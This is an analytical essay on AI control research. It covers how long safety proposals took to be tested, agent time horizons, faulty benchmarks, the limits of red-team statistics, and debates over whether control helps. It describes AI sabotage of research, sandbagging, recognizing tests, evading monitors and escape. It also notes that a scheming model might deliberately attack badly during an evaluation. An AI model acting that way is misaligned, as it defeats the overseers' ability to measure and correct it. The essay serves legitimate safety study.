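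Publishing habits fit the dates better. Preference learning, debate, control and weak-to-strong generalization were introduced in papers that included experiments, while sandwiching, auditing for language models and ELK were introduced as proposals. This difference explains the zero delays almost by definition, but not why it took between one and nearly four years for anyone to test the proposals.

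Every first test in the table had an independent way to establish the right answer, so ground truth looks close to necessary. It isn't enough, because answer keys for sandwiching and planted flaws for auditing were available long before anyone used them. Capable models also mattered. Preference learning took off once algorithms could learn complicated games, and the control and weak-to-strong papers both used GPT-4. But researchers could have run a smaller weak-to-strong experiment with older models, so GPT-4 can't fully explain that paper's timing.

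How quickly an idea can be tested seems to depend less on having the right people than on the question they ask. Christiano helped write the papers that introduced preference learning, debate and ELK. Preference learning was put to something like its intended use immediately, debate took eight years, and ELK has no clear case of such use yet. This is only weak evidence against the importance of a practised team, because other people ran many of the later tests.

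Control may still have needed to be set up as a game. Researchers can test preference learning and weak-to-strong generalization with a score and no opponent, because the claims in those areas are about how well a system learns. Claims about control are about what happens when an AI works against its safeguards, so a test has to include something that works against them.

Seven cases are too few to show which explanation is right, especially since they are all well-known ideas and control was included because it was tested early. The explanations also overlap, since the ideas that were tested quickly tended to have checkable tasks, good enough models and researchers ready to run experiments. A fairer comparison would start with every safety proposal published in a given year, including the forgotten ones, classify each before looking at what happened to it, and then record how long it went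 untested.

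## Experiments with agents that work over many steps

After the first test of AI control, there was a second wait before the first tests with agents. In Redwood's 2023 experiment, the untrusted model only wrote a short program. Tests in which it could use tools and take many steps came mostly in 2025. Control is difficult to compare with debate and preference learning because they differ in so many ways, but between these two kinds of control test, the idea and the rules stayed the same and only the task changed. The second wait therefore suggests that clear rules weren't enough to make testing with agents possible in 2023.

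General surveys of the field give a rough sequence of what came after that experiment:

- 2024: Researchers tested whether two Claude models could lead people into bad business decisions, in an experiment that Transformer describes.
- 2025: Arb Research lists SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage and monitoring in which the models work as agents.
- 2025: The same list has a study by Aryan Bhatt and colleagues on controlling agents, and another by Jon Kutasov and colleagues that evaluates safeguards for them.
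- By 2026: The UK's AI Security Institute had used a simulation to test whether leading models would undermine AI safety research. Transformer reports that it found nothing concerning, though a model that recognized the test might have behaved well for that reason.

Arb Research's list for 2025 has about 20 pieces of work on control, and five of their titles mention agents. Its reviewers spent only about two hours on each research area, so they may have missed earlier or smaller tests.

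Researchers' main worry has also changed. At a recent conference on control, the biggest concern was research sabotage, according to the publication Transformer. In this kind of sabotage, an AI fudges numbers, hides bad results or steers people towards the wrong questions. This happens over weeks of work, so a test on one short program can't represent it.

### What a multi-step test needs

Suppose a company asks the red team's agent to move its customer records to a new database, and the agent also tries to leak one confidential record. To test this, testers have to build a working simulation of a small company and find out what happened in it, whereas in the 2023 experiment they could collect a program and run it.

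The agent must be able to finish the job. If it can't work out how to open the old database, it won't move or leak any records, and the safeguards will look perfect. Testers therefore need a task that the agent often completes and a harmful goal that it often achieves without safeguards.

The software around the agent also has to work. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give a checklist for benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers compare models. They recommend telling the agent which versions of its tools it has, stopping the test if an outside service fails, and clearing away anything left from the previous run. Designers should keep the answers out of the agent's reach and freeze the environment when they release the benchmark. They can also write a program that solves each task automatically, to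 show that a solution exists.

Testers can score the useful work by comparing the final database with a correct one. There may be several acceptable ways to organize the records, so a good score has to allow for all of them.

Finding out whether harm occurred is harder. Knowing the red team's intent isn't enough, because an agent might try to leak the record and fail, or damage something that nobody thought to check. For ordinary benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues recommend that designers also check parts of the system that the task shouldn't affect, such as files that should stay unchanged. In a control evaluation, much of the harm would show up in those parts.

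These experiments take labour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes the process for ordinary agent tests. METR's staff first connect the model to a "scaffold", software that gives it tools and passes the results back to it. They try different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks to bring out the model's full ability, then run it six times on each of the main tasks, for roughly 1,000 runs in all. This takes a day in theory but at least one or two weeks in practice, because the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. A control evaluation also needs a red team and a blue team.

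### Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

METR also produced the best-known measure of agent ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's time horizon as the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes people. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

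Kwa and colleagues estimated it in four steps:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Converting a data file by working out the rules from examples took 56 minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster took eight hours.
2. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the successful attempts. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.
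3. They ran each model about eight times on each task.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time.

The curve has this form, where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

Pr(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon has an 80 per cent chance on a 15-minute task, which is a quarter of its horizon, and a 20 per cent chance on a four-hour task. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time was between a sixth and a quarter of their horizon, so β = 1 is a reasonable rough value.

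A 50 per cent success rate can also be an average of very different rates on individual tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons with 228 tasks. The last column below applies the formula with β = 1 to a task that takes a person one hour:

| Model | Released | Time horizon in minutes (likely range) | Chance on a one-hour task |
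|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | 6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 60 (32–106) | 50% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 (74–201) | 67% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 (117–480) | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 320 (170–729) | 84% |

METR corrected a mistake in its method that March, but the pattern held. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because it could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few that it failed.

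In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* gives the model's horizon as 16 hours. METR warned at the same time that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Estimates of 30 to 40 hours for newer models are extrapolations from other scores.

METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. That matters for control because an AI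 doing safety research would do a lot of this kind of work, and testers would struggle to score it whether or not the AI was sabotaging it.

### How far to trust the horizons

The exact figures are uncertain. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the original tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models improved during 2025. METR (2026) estimates that its choice of tasks often makes the figures uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but their doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent.

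Errors of this size don't matter much for dating the first useful agent tests. Multiplying GPT-4's horizon by 2.3 gives about 8 minutes, and dividing Claude Opus 4.5's by 2.3 still gives more than two hours.

A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's horizons with figures from inside AI companies. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80 per cent of the time on METR tasks of about four hours. On real work, models reached that rate on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for impossible requests and broken tools. Marcus also objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that METR's tasks cover only software.

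Part of this gap may come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A job that takes a company's own engineer 16 minutes might take a contractor between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. Naam thinks the gap is too large for this to explain, since the companies were using newer and stronger models. Whatever the cause, a control evaluation that copies a company's real work will probably need shorter tasks than the horizons suggest.

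### What the dates suggest

The dates of the control tests fit the growth in agent ability well. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, are about 5 or 6 minutes, hardly longer than for GPT-4. Lee gives 40 minutes for o1, which came out in December 2024. The agent tests on Arb Research's list followed in 2025.

A test with a 2023 agent would also have been hard to learn from. Suppose the useful task and the harmful one would each take a person an hour. If the two tasks are independent, the chances in the table mean that GPT-4 would complete both in about 0.3 per cent of runs, so a blue team facing it would look almost perfect even with no safeguards. Claude Opus 4.5 would complete both in about 71 per cent of runs.

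The way GPT-4 failed supports the same conclusion. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version and found that in 12 of them it had kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 failed runs by o1. An agent that can't recover when something unexpected happens is a poor stand-in for a scheming model, which would have to cope with safeguards it hadn't seen before.

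*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives good reason to doubt this explanation. It reanalyses the data without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take humans longer, and finds that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If this is right, GPT-4 may have been almost as good at half-hour tasks as at three-minute ones. The calculation above would then underestimate GPT-4, and a small agent test might have been possible in 2023.

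The tools for testing agents also improved in those years. METR built its own software for running agent tests in 2023 and later moved to Inspect, a free framework from the UK's AI Security Institute that many groups now use. Shared tools would have made agent tests easier to run by 2025 even if the models had not improved. Researchers may also have seen little reason to test safeguards for agents before companies had agents worth using.

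So the rules alone clearly don't explain the delay, but it's harder to say how much of it was due to weak models and how much to missing software. SWE-bench helps a little in separating these two causes, because it gave researchers a realistic software environment in 2023.

### The rise and decline of SWE-bench

The tasks in SWE-bench are real problems that people reported in open-source software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent gets the code and the report and has to write a fix, and tests then check whether the fix works. The benchmark came out in 2023, the same year as the control paper, so difficult software tasks with automatic scoring were available almost from the start. SWE-bench didn't measure harm, so a control team would have had to add a way to do that.

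Models improved quickly on SWE-bench. Kwa and colleagues calculated time horizons from results on SWE-bench Verified, a version OpenAI introduced in 2024 with tests that people had vetted by hand. From late 2023 through 2024, those horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The difference may come partly from the time labels, which were estimates of how long an engineer who already knew the code would need. But agents improved rapidly on both sets of tasks just before the first control tests with agents, in an environment that had existed all along. This suggests that weak models, rather than missing software, were the main cause of the delay, at least for programming tasks.

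By then SWE-bench Verified had become an industry standard, but it had faults too. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed the tests on 5.2 per cent of the tasks without correctly fixing the problem. The leading agents had such similar scores that these errors made 24 per cent of the top 50 places on the leaderboard wrong.

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark. Vetting by hand had kept it useful for only about two years. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The benchmark therefore overstated models' ability in some cases and understated it in others.

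A control team that borrowed these tasks would have both problems. It might credit its agent with useful work that the agent had only remembered, and it might conclude that safeguards had blocked good work when faulty tests were the cause.

### How often agent tests are faulty

SWE-bench isn't unusual. Zhu and colleagues looked at 17 widely used agent benchmarks and assessed ten of them in detail. Their checklist has 43 items in three groups. Ten items cover whether an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability in question, 20 cover whether a passing score means that the agent completed the task, and 13 cover whether the designers properly reported the benchmark's limits.

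Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task setup, and seven had faults in scoring. All ten had shortcomings in reporting, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design. The researchers chose popular benchmarks rather than a random sample, so the proportions may not hold for agent tests in general. Less popular benchmarks could easily be worse, since fewer people have looked for their mistakes.

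Zhu and colleagues also measured how much some of the faults mattered:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service) | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can reach the files that score them | 100% possible without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests try too narrow a range of inputs | About 31 points too high |
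| WebArena (using websites) | Loose matching of answers and an unchecked AI judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | Websites changed after the benchmark came out | 28 points too low in one section |

The τ-bench fault is especially relevant to control. Some of the benchmark's simulated customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should then leave the booking unchanged. An agent that returned empty answers to everything therefore scored 38 per cent on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35 per cent.

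The checklist seems to help. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to CVE-Bench, a test of computer security skills, they removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points. METR had to make similar repairs for its January 2026 update. It removed 15 of its 170 original tasks and changed another 53, often because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily cheat. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, mainly because of the new set of tasks.

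A broken tool makes a model look weaker than it is in an ordinary benchmark, but in a control evaluation it can make the safeguards look stronger than they are, because an attack that fails for any reason counts as harm prevented. Researchers can check for this by running the attack with the safeguards switched off. Suppose a red team succeeds in 4 runs out of 100 against a set of safeguards. If it succeeds in 80 out of 100 without them, the safeguards stopped 95 per cent of the attacks that would have worked. If it succeeds in only 5 without them, because the agent couldn't open the database, the test provides almost no evidence about the safeguards.

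## What a passed test shows, and what critics say it misses

Suppose a company runs a control evaluation in which every tool works and the agent is clearly capable of the attack. The red team tries to leak a customer record 300 times, and the safeguards stop every attempt. This is the best possible result from 300 attempts, but safeguards that fail on average once in every hundred attempts could still produce it.

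If each attempt has the same chance p of getting through, the chance that the safeguards stop all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a value of p is too high to believe if it would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value that survives this rule satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is about 3/n, so the limit is 1 per cent after 300 clean attempts and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. To lower it to one in a million, the red team would need about three million clean attempts.

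An AI in real use may also get more than one chance. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, calculates that an AI with a 1 per cent chance per attempt has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The risk is lower if the safeguards report each attempt they block, because the company can then switch the AI off after the first report.

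Both formulas assume that the attempts are independent. If the red team had one idea and ran it 300 times, the company has learned a lot about that idea but almost nothing about any other. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had a similar problem. Its blue team had to work out which of ten models were hiding their abilities, and ten were too few to cover the strategies open to a red team. Even a perfect score on ten independent cases would be compatible with an error rate of 26 per cent. The researchers couldn't repeat the game to get better figures, because the blue team would already know the answers.

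### A cipher that nobody could break for eleven years

As with ciphers, failed attacks can't prove that a set of safeguards is secure. Google DeepMind's researchers write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that stress tests have "more power in establishing vulnerabilities" than in establishing guarantees. They still count it as some evidence of robustness when a well-resourced and motivated team finds no vulnerabilities. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) is more pessimistic and concludes that even several rounds of red-teaming and retraining can't make a model dependably safe.

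DeepMind's researchers give an example from 2018, when several papers at a machine learning conference defended image classifiers in roughly the same way. Within months, other researchers designed stronger attacks that completely defeated six of the seven defences they tried and partly defeated the seventh.

Those defences were only a few months old. SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, had a much longer record, because David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed the method behind it in 2011. Two people each take a secret walk through a huge network of mathematical curves and publish where they end up. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's endpoint, and both arrive at the same place, which becomes their shared key. To make this work, they also have to publish a little extra information about their walks.

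The US standards agency NIST started a competition for such schemes in 2017. According to Communications of the ACM, it accepted 69 of 82 candidates for the first round, and SIKE was one of eight remaining in July 2022. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that used the extra information to retrace a secret walk. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* reports that the attack broke the weakest version of SIKE in 62 minutes and the strongest in just under a day. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a smaller version, and Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, noted that the new program broke that version in less than five minutes on a single processor core. NIST's page on the finalists, *Round 4 Submissions*, now carries a notice from SIKE's designers that nobody should use it.

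The attack relied on a 1997 theorem that was older than the scheme. Decru had been trying to extend the method to another kind of cryptography, not to break anything. Once the two researchers came across the theorem, they had the attack in a day or two. Kristin Lauter, who helped found this branch of cryptography and had worked on the kind of surface the attack used, told Quanta Magazine "shame on me" for not having thought of it.

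Eleven years of failed attacks were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed. The failures weren't independent, because everyone who tried lacked the same idea. The 3/n rule can't account for this because it has no term for attacks nobody has thought of.

Control evaluations have had far less scrutiny than SIKE, which had a public specification, a cash prize and specialists all over the world studying it. A very small team ran the first control project in a few months. But a company's safeguards only have to hold against the models it runs, and the company can change the safeguards when it gets a new model, whereas a cipher has to hold against everybody for as long as the messages matter. The competition also served its purpose, because researchers broke SIKE before people depended on it. Jao's reaction was that "at least it got broken now". A company gets the same benefit only if its red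 team finds the weakness before its AI does.

### When the test underrates the attacker

A control evaluation limits the risk only if the company's AI is no better at attacking than the red team was. That may not be true if the company's AI is more capable than the red team, if the AI playing the attacker hid some of its ability, or if that AI behaved differently once it recognized a test.

The usual remedy for a weak red team is to give it an advantage. DeepMind's researchers suggest telling the red team exactly how the safeguards work, or making the safeguards less strict than they would be in real use. They also want the red team to be separate from the people who designed the safeguards, so that the two don't share blind spots. These precautions are sensible, but nobody knows how large an advantage makes up for a given difference in ability.

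*Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (2026) tried a stronger opponent against audits, in which investigators try to find out what a model is hiding. Its automated red team knew about the audits in advance and led them to confident but wrong conclusions. Control evaluations differ from audits, but safeguards that score well against an unprepared red team could easily fail against a prepared one.

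Hidden ability is harder to deal with, because testers may not know that the model is hiding anything. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse than it could. If the model playing the attacker sandbagged in a control evaluation, the safeguards would look better than they are.

The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes an experiment by Ryd and colleagues on whether training can restore abilities that a model deliberately hides. A red team trained an open model to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90 per cent of cases. A blue team then tried to restore the model's real performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming problems. The blue team had only ten answers it knew to be right and a much weaker model to supervise the training, because the people testing a future AI may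 understand less than it does. The red team knew the blue team's methods and could prepare for them.

Rewarding the model for answers that the weak supervisor liked rarely worked, because the model learned to produce convincing wrong ones. Training it to imitate the supervisor's answers before rewarding it recovered 88 to 99 per cent of its real performance. Imitating the ten known answers alone recovered 83 to 99 per cent. A very small number of answers known to be correct was therefore enough to recover most of the model's performance, which is encouraging for tests on code but less encouraging for tests on research that nobody can check.

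These results held only while the model couldn't tell training from real use. When the researchers gave it a way to tell, the share recovered with the weakest supervisor fell from 88 to 36 per cent in mathematics and from 99 to 60 per cent in science. The sandbagging was artificial, and The Decoder notes that it may have been shallower than the kind a model would develop on its own. The tasks were also short. For both reasons, the successful results seem optimistic.

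### Models that recognize a test

Ryd and colleagues gave their model the means to tell tests from ordinary use, but many models can already do this to some extent. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures this ability by collecting records of both and asking leading models to identify the tests. If a model underperforms or cheats because it has recognized a test, the test no longer measures what it is supposed to.

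Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked inside six open models for signs of the same thing. They took 16 pairs of sentences from an earlier study, each pair containing one statement that the model was talking to a real user and one that it was talking to an evaluator. They used the differences in the model's internal activity to build simple detectors, which they tried on questions from a test of honesty and messages from real users. Given one of each, the best detector for every model picked out the test question more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

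Another AI read 3,000 answers from each model and found that at least 93.9 per cent showed no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The detector's reading on a question barely predicted whether the model would mention a test in its answer. Testers who only read what a model writes could therefore miss most of what it has noticed. However, questions from an honesty test differ from ordinary messages in subject and style, so the detectors may have been responding partly to that difference rather than to a belief about being tested.

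It is less clear how much this awareness changes what models do. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, added a note to every prompt saying it was part of an evaluation. The bias fell sharply in almost all the models tested. Without the note, most models showed few clear signs of suspecting a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a contrary result, in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites evidence that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. At least one outside evaluator refused to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator didn't trust the results.

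Control evaluations are less vulnerable to this problem than alignment tests, because the red team tells the model to attack, so it has no good behaviour to fake. But this helps only if the model tries its hardest. A scheming model that recognized a control evaluation would have a good reason to attack badly, since the company might then trust the safeguards.

### Which attacks the test has to cover

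A capable and willing red team can still spend all its time on the wrong attacks. Exam designers call the relevant standard content validity, meaning that the questions represent the whole subject. An arithmetic exam can be well written and fairly marked but still be a poor test of mathematics as a whole.

Stanford AIMS Lab applies the idea to red-teaming by comparing two ways to use 50 hours. Fifty people could spend an hour each on many kinds of attack, or five experts could spend ten hours each on a single kind. The first plan tests more kinds of attack, while the second finds harder attacks, which separate good defences from very good ones. With either plan, testers should first write a specification that lists the kinds of attack, the minimum number of attempts at each, how difficult they should be, and what counts as success. Without one, testers can't tell what share of the possible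 attacks they covered.

Covering more kinds of attack leaves fewer attempts at each, so the test shows less about each one. If the company's red team spends all 300 attempts on leaking records, a clean result puts an upper limit of 1 per cent on that attack's success rate. If it divides them equally among six kinds of sabotage, each gets 50 attempts, and the limit for each rises to about 6 per cent.

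The scoring also has to be valid. Suppose that 1 per cent of attacks really succeed, and that the judge recognizes 90 per cent of the successes but also counts 2 per cent of the failures as successes. The reported rate will be

0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.9%

which is nearly three times the true one. If the judge makes more mistakes about one company's model than another's, the first model can look more dangerous when the two are equally safe. Some sets of test questions have a similar fault. One counted a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful, so a model that gave ordinary advice lost marks for safety.

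Content validity was fairly easy to achieve in the first control experiment because the short coding problems involved one kind of harm, and the red team knew where it had put that harm. Control researchers now worry most about research sabotage, which has no agreed list of forms. A specification for it would have to cover misleading advice, neglected experiments and badly chosen questions, some of which look exactly like honest mistakes.

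### Whether easy tests drew effort to the wrong problem

Better red teams and specifications would make control evaluations more accurate. But *The Case Against AI Control Research*, which John Wentworth published in January 2025, argues that even an accurate evaluation measures a fairly small part of the danger. Redwood chose control partly because it was easy to test, so if Wentworth is right, ease of testing may have led good researchers to work on a minor problem.

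Wentworth begins with a simple model in which early transformative AI is roughly as capable as people, and a far more dangerous superintelligence comes later. On this view, early AI is unlikely to destroy humanity directly, and the important question is whether it solves the alignment problems of superintelligence. It can fail at that without any scheming. For example, it might produce "slop", research that looks sound but isn't, and a company might build a superintelligence relying on it.

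The obvious checks may not help. If researchers ask the AI to criticize its own proposal, it may produce arguments that satisfy them, because such arguments are much easier to find than a real solution. Even if they examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, its research could still be wrong. A company in this scenario could legitimately pass every control evaluation and be no safer as a result.

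Many researchers put the chance of disaster between 2 and 20 per cent because they think that is how likely early AI is to scheme successfully. Wentworth finds the range sensible for that danger, but disagrees with them about everything else that could go wrong. Wentworth also thinks that control methods won't carry over to superintelligence, and says that most control researchers don't expect them to.

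Shlegeris replied that this was a reasonable account of control's main limits, but a poor argument for giving control less than, say, 20 per cent of safety research effort. Shlegeris said it seemed "quite robustly good" to stop early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale, and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to ignore the problem. Shlegeris also thought control would probably reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" systems, while admitting that the phrase was vague. Shlegeris hadn't published a detailed estimate of how much any of this mattered.

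Another reader objected that several of the failures Wentworth describes are failures of leadership, such as a company never asking its AI for help with safety, and that the rest threaten every kind of safety research equally. Wentworth answered that technical knowledge affects leadership too, because managers and regulators can act sensibly much more easily when a field is as well understood as electrical engineering.

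A third reader supplied some invented numbers, which make the disagreement easier to see. Humanity has to survive both stages, so the chances multiply:

| Extra spending | Survives early AI | Survives superintelligence | Survives both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| $1 billion on control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| $1 billion on alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |

The reader concluded that both were well worth funding, though money spent on alignment would achieve far more. If each billion roughly doubles the odds of surviving one stage, money does the most good at whichever stage is riskier. For example, with a 50 per cent chance of surviving early AI and a 90 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence, the overall chance would be 45 per cent. A billion spent on control would raise it to 60 per cent, and a billion spent on alignment to only 47 per cent.

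If the later danger is as large as the table assumes, control's ease of testing does not make up for leaving that danger unsolved. Much faster progress can justify working on a smaller problem, and control researchers can at least see which of their safeguards work. But in the table, even a perfect solution to the early stage would raise the overall chance only to 1 per cent, which is less than alignment achieves with its first billion.

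However, the table treats the stages as separate, and they probably aren't. If control prevents early AIs from sabotaging alignment research, it also improves the chances at the second stage. Redwood had mostly left this part of control for later, because preventing concentrated catastrophes was simpler to study. So ease of testing influenced which problem came first within control. It is harder to say whether it also drew people away from better work elsewhere, because that depends on what they would otherwise have done.

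About eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that the two had found their real disagreement but never argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. To win the argument, Wentworth would need evidence for that view from models capable of doing research. Wentworth would also need to identify other work that reduces the larger risk, because the size of a risk doesn't guarantee that anyone can do useful work on it. Shlegeris would need the missing estimate of the early risk, and control evaluations in which the AI does research that is hard to check. If the safeguards made that research more reliable, that would address much of Wentworth's complaint.

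### Whether control could make things worse

Wentworth thinks control achieves little. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, argued in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (March 2025) that it might do harm. He argues that control doesn't matter much if alignment is going well, but that if alignment is failing, control stops the smaller incidents that would have alarmed people and leaves the ones too big for it to stop. Kulveit thinks society would have learned from the smaller incidents and stopped most of them anyway, since it is hard for any single agent to take over the world.

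Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every year, every five years and every ten years, but not the one that comes every fifty. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

Greenblatt replied that looking for misbehaviour should produce more evidence of misalignment. Kulveit's argument requires incidents that control would prevent, that would provoke a strong response, and that carry little risk of catastrophe. Greenblatt thinks such incidents are rare. A power-seeking AI would do best to sabotage work inside the company or run unmonitored copies of itself there. People outside the company would not see this, and without control the company might not either. Escape is the main exception, but Greenblatt doubts that an AI would escape and cause obvious damage before it had a good chance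 of winning. Greenblatt also expects control to prevent some disasters directly, and would be much less enthusiastic about it if its only benefit were evidence.

Kulveit answered that it matters who gets the evidence. A company's safety team may learn that its model tried something, while the public hears only that the safety systems worked as intended. Aviation became safer because crashes killed people and governments reacted, even where the industry already knew about the faults. Kulveit's example from AI is Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Sydney alarmed people outside the industry, and proper control would probably have kept them from seeing it. Greenblatt didn't think Sydney had done much to motivate a response.

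They also disagree about what a test can measure. Kulveit expects AIs to gain influence inside companies through long conversations with the staff, which typical safeguards wouldn't cover, and doubts that anyone could easily evaluate whether an AI was leading people astray. Greenblatt thinks control researchers can study this like any other danger. Such a test would be awkward to run, though, because the red team would have to win people over slowly and the testers would have to decide which changes of mind counted as harm.

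One critic of Kulveit's post thought it wrong to let a medium-sized catastrophe happen for the sake of the lesson. Kulveit replied that the post didn't call for anyone to create warning shots on purpose. Kulveit is still asking people to leave some dangers in place, so the argument needs strong evidence. Kulveit would have to identify incidents that meet all three of Greenblatt's conditions, and show that the public response to them reduced the risk by more than the incidents raised it. Greenblatt would have to show that companies that catch their AIs misbehaving tell the public enough to matter, or at least change course themselves. Kulveit doubts they would take strong action, and asked whether Greenblatt expected any AI company to shut down after catching its new model sabotaging its work.

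## What practice at AI companies has shown since

About two and a half years after Redwood first tested AI control, several AI companies were using parts of it on their own agents. *ControlConf 2026*, FAR.AI's account from May 2026, describes the change. A year earlier, control had mostly been a topic of discussion among researchers, with scattered papers, a few blog posts, and dedicated teams at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. By May 2026, OpenAI reported using its leading models to monitor its internal coding agents. The monitors could read the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Anthropic and Meta had added sabotage tests to recent system cards, the reports companies publish about new models. In these tests, an agent tries to complete both a main task and a hidden side task without a monitor detecting the side task.

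Anthropic had also released an "auto mode" for Claude Code, its programming agent, in which a model, rather than the user, approves or blocks each action. This saves users a lot of clicking, so Anthropic may have wanted it even without any worry about scheming.

FAR.AI hosted the conference with Redwood, so it had some reason to present the field as growing. The dated list of publications in METR's *Updates* supports the general sequence, though. The table below counts the months from Redwood's paper of 12 December 2023:

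| Step | Date | Months, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Control is still mostly research | Spring 2025 | 17 |
| METR reviews an Anthropic report on sabotage risk | 28 October 2025 | 22 |
| METR reports on its attempt to beat Anthropic's monitoring | 26 March 2026 | 27 |
| FAR.AI describes monitoring at OpenAI and sabotage tests at Anthropic and Meta | 11 May 2026 | 29 |
| METR and Redwood begin a similar attempt at OpenAI | 21 July 2026 | 31 |
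| Anthropic announces employee-like access for METR | 15 October 2026 | 34 |
| OpenAI announces four embedded assessors | 16 November 2026 | 35 |

Most of these are publication dates, so the companies had started somewhat earlier.

The lag from first test to use also depends on what counts as use. A company might monitor its agents for mistakes without considering that one could be plotting against it, and FAR.AI calls the new systems only "control-like". Control also involves testing the monitoring against an opponent. The earliest such test of a company's own monitoring on METR's list is from March 2026, a lag of 27 months. Learning from human preferences took longer to reach ChatGPT, which came out more than five years after the 2017 paper, though OpenAI had used the method in less famous models before that.

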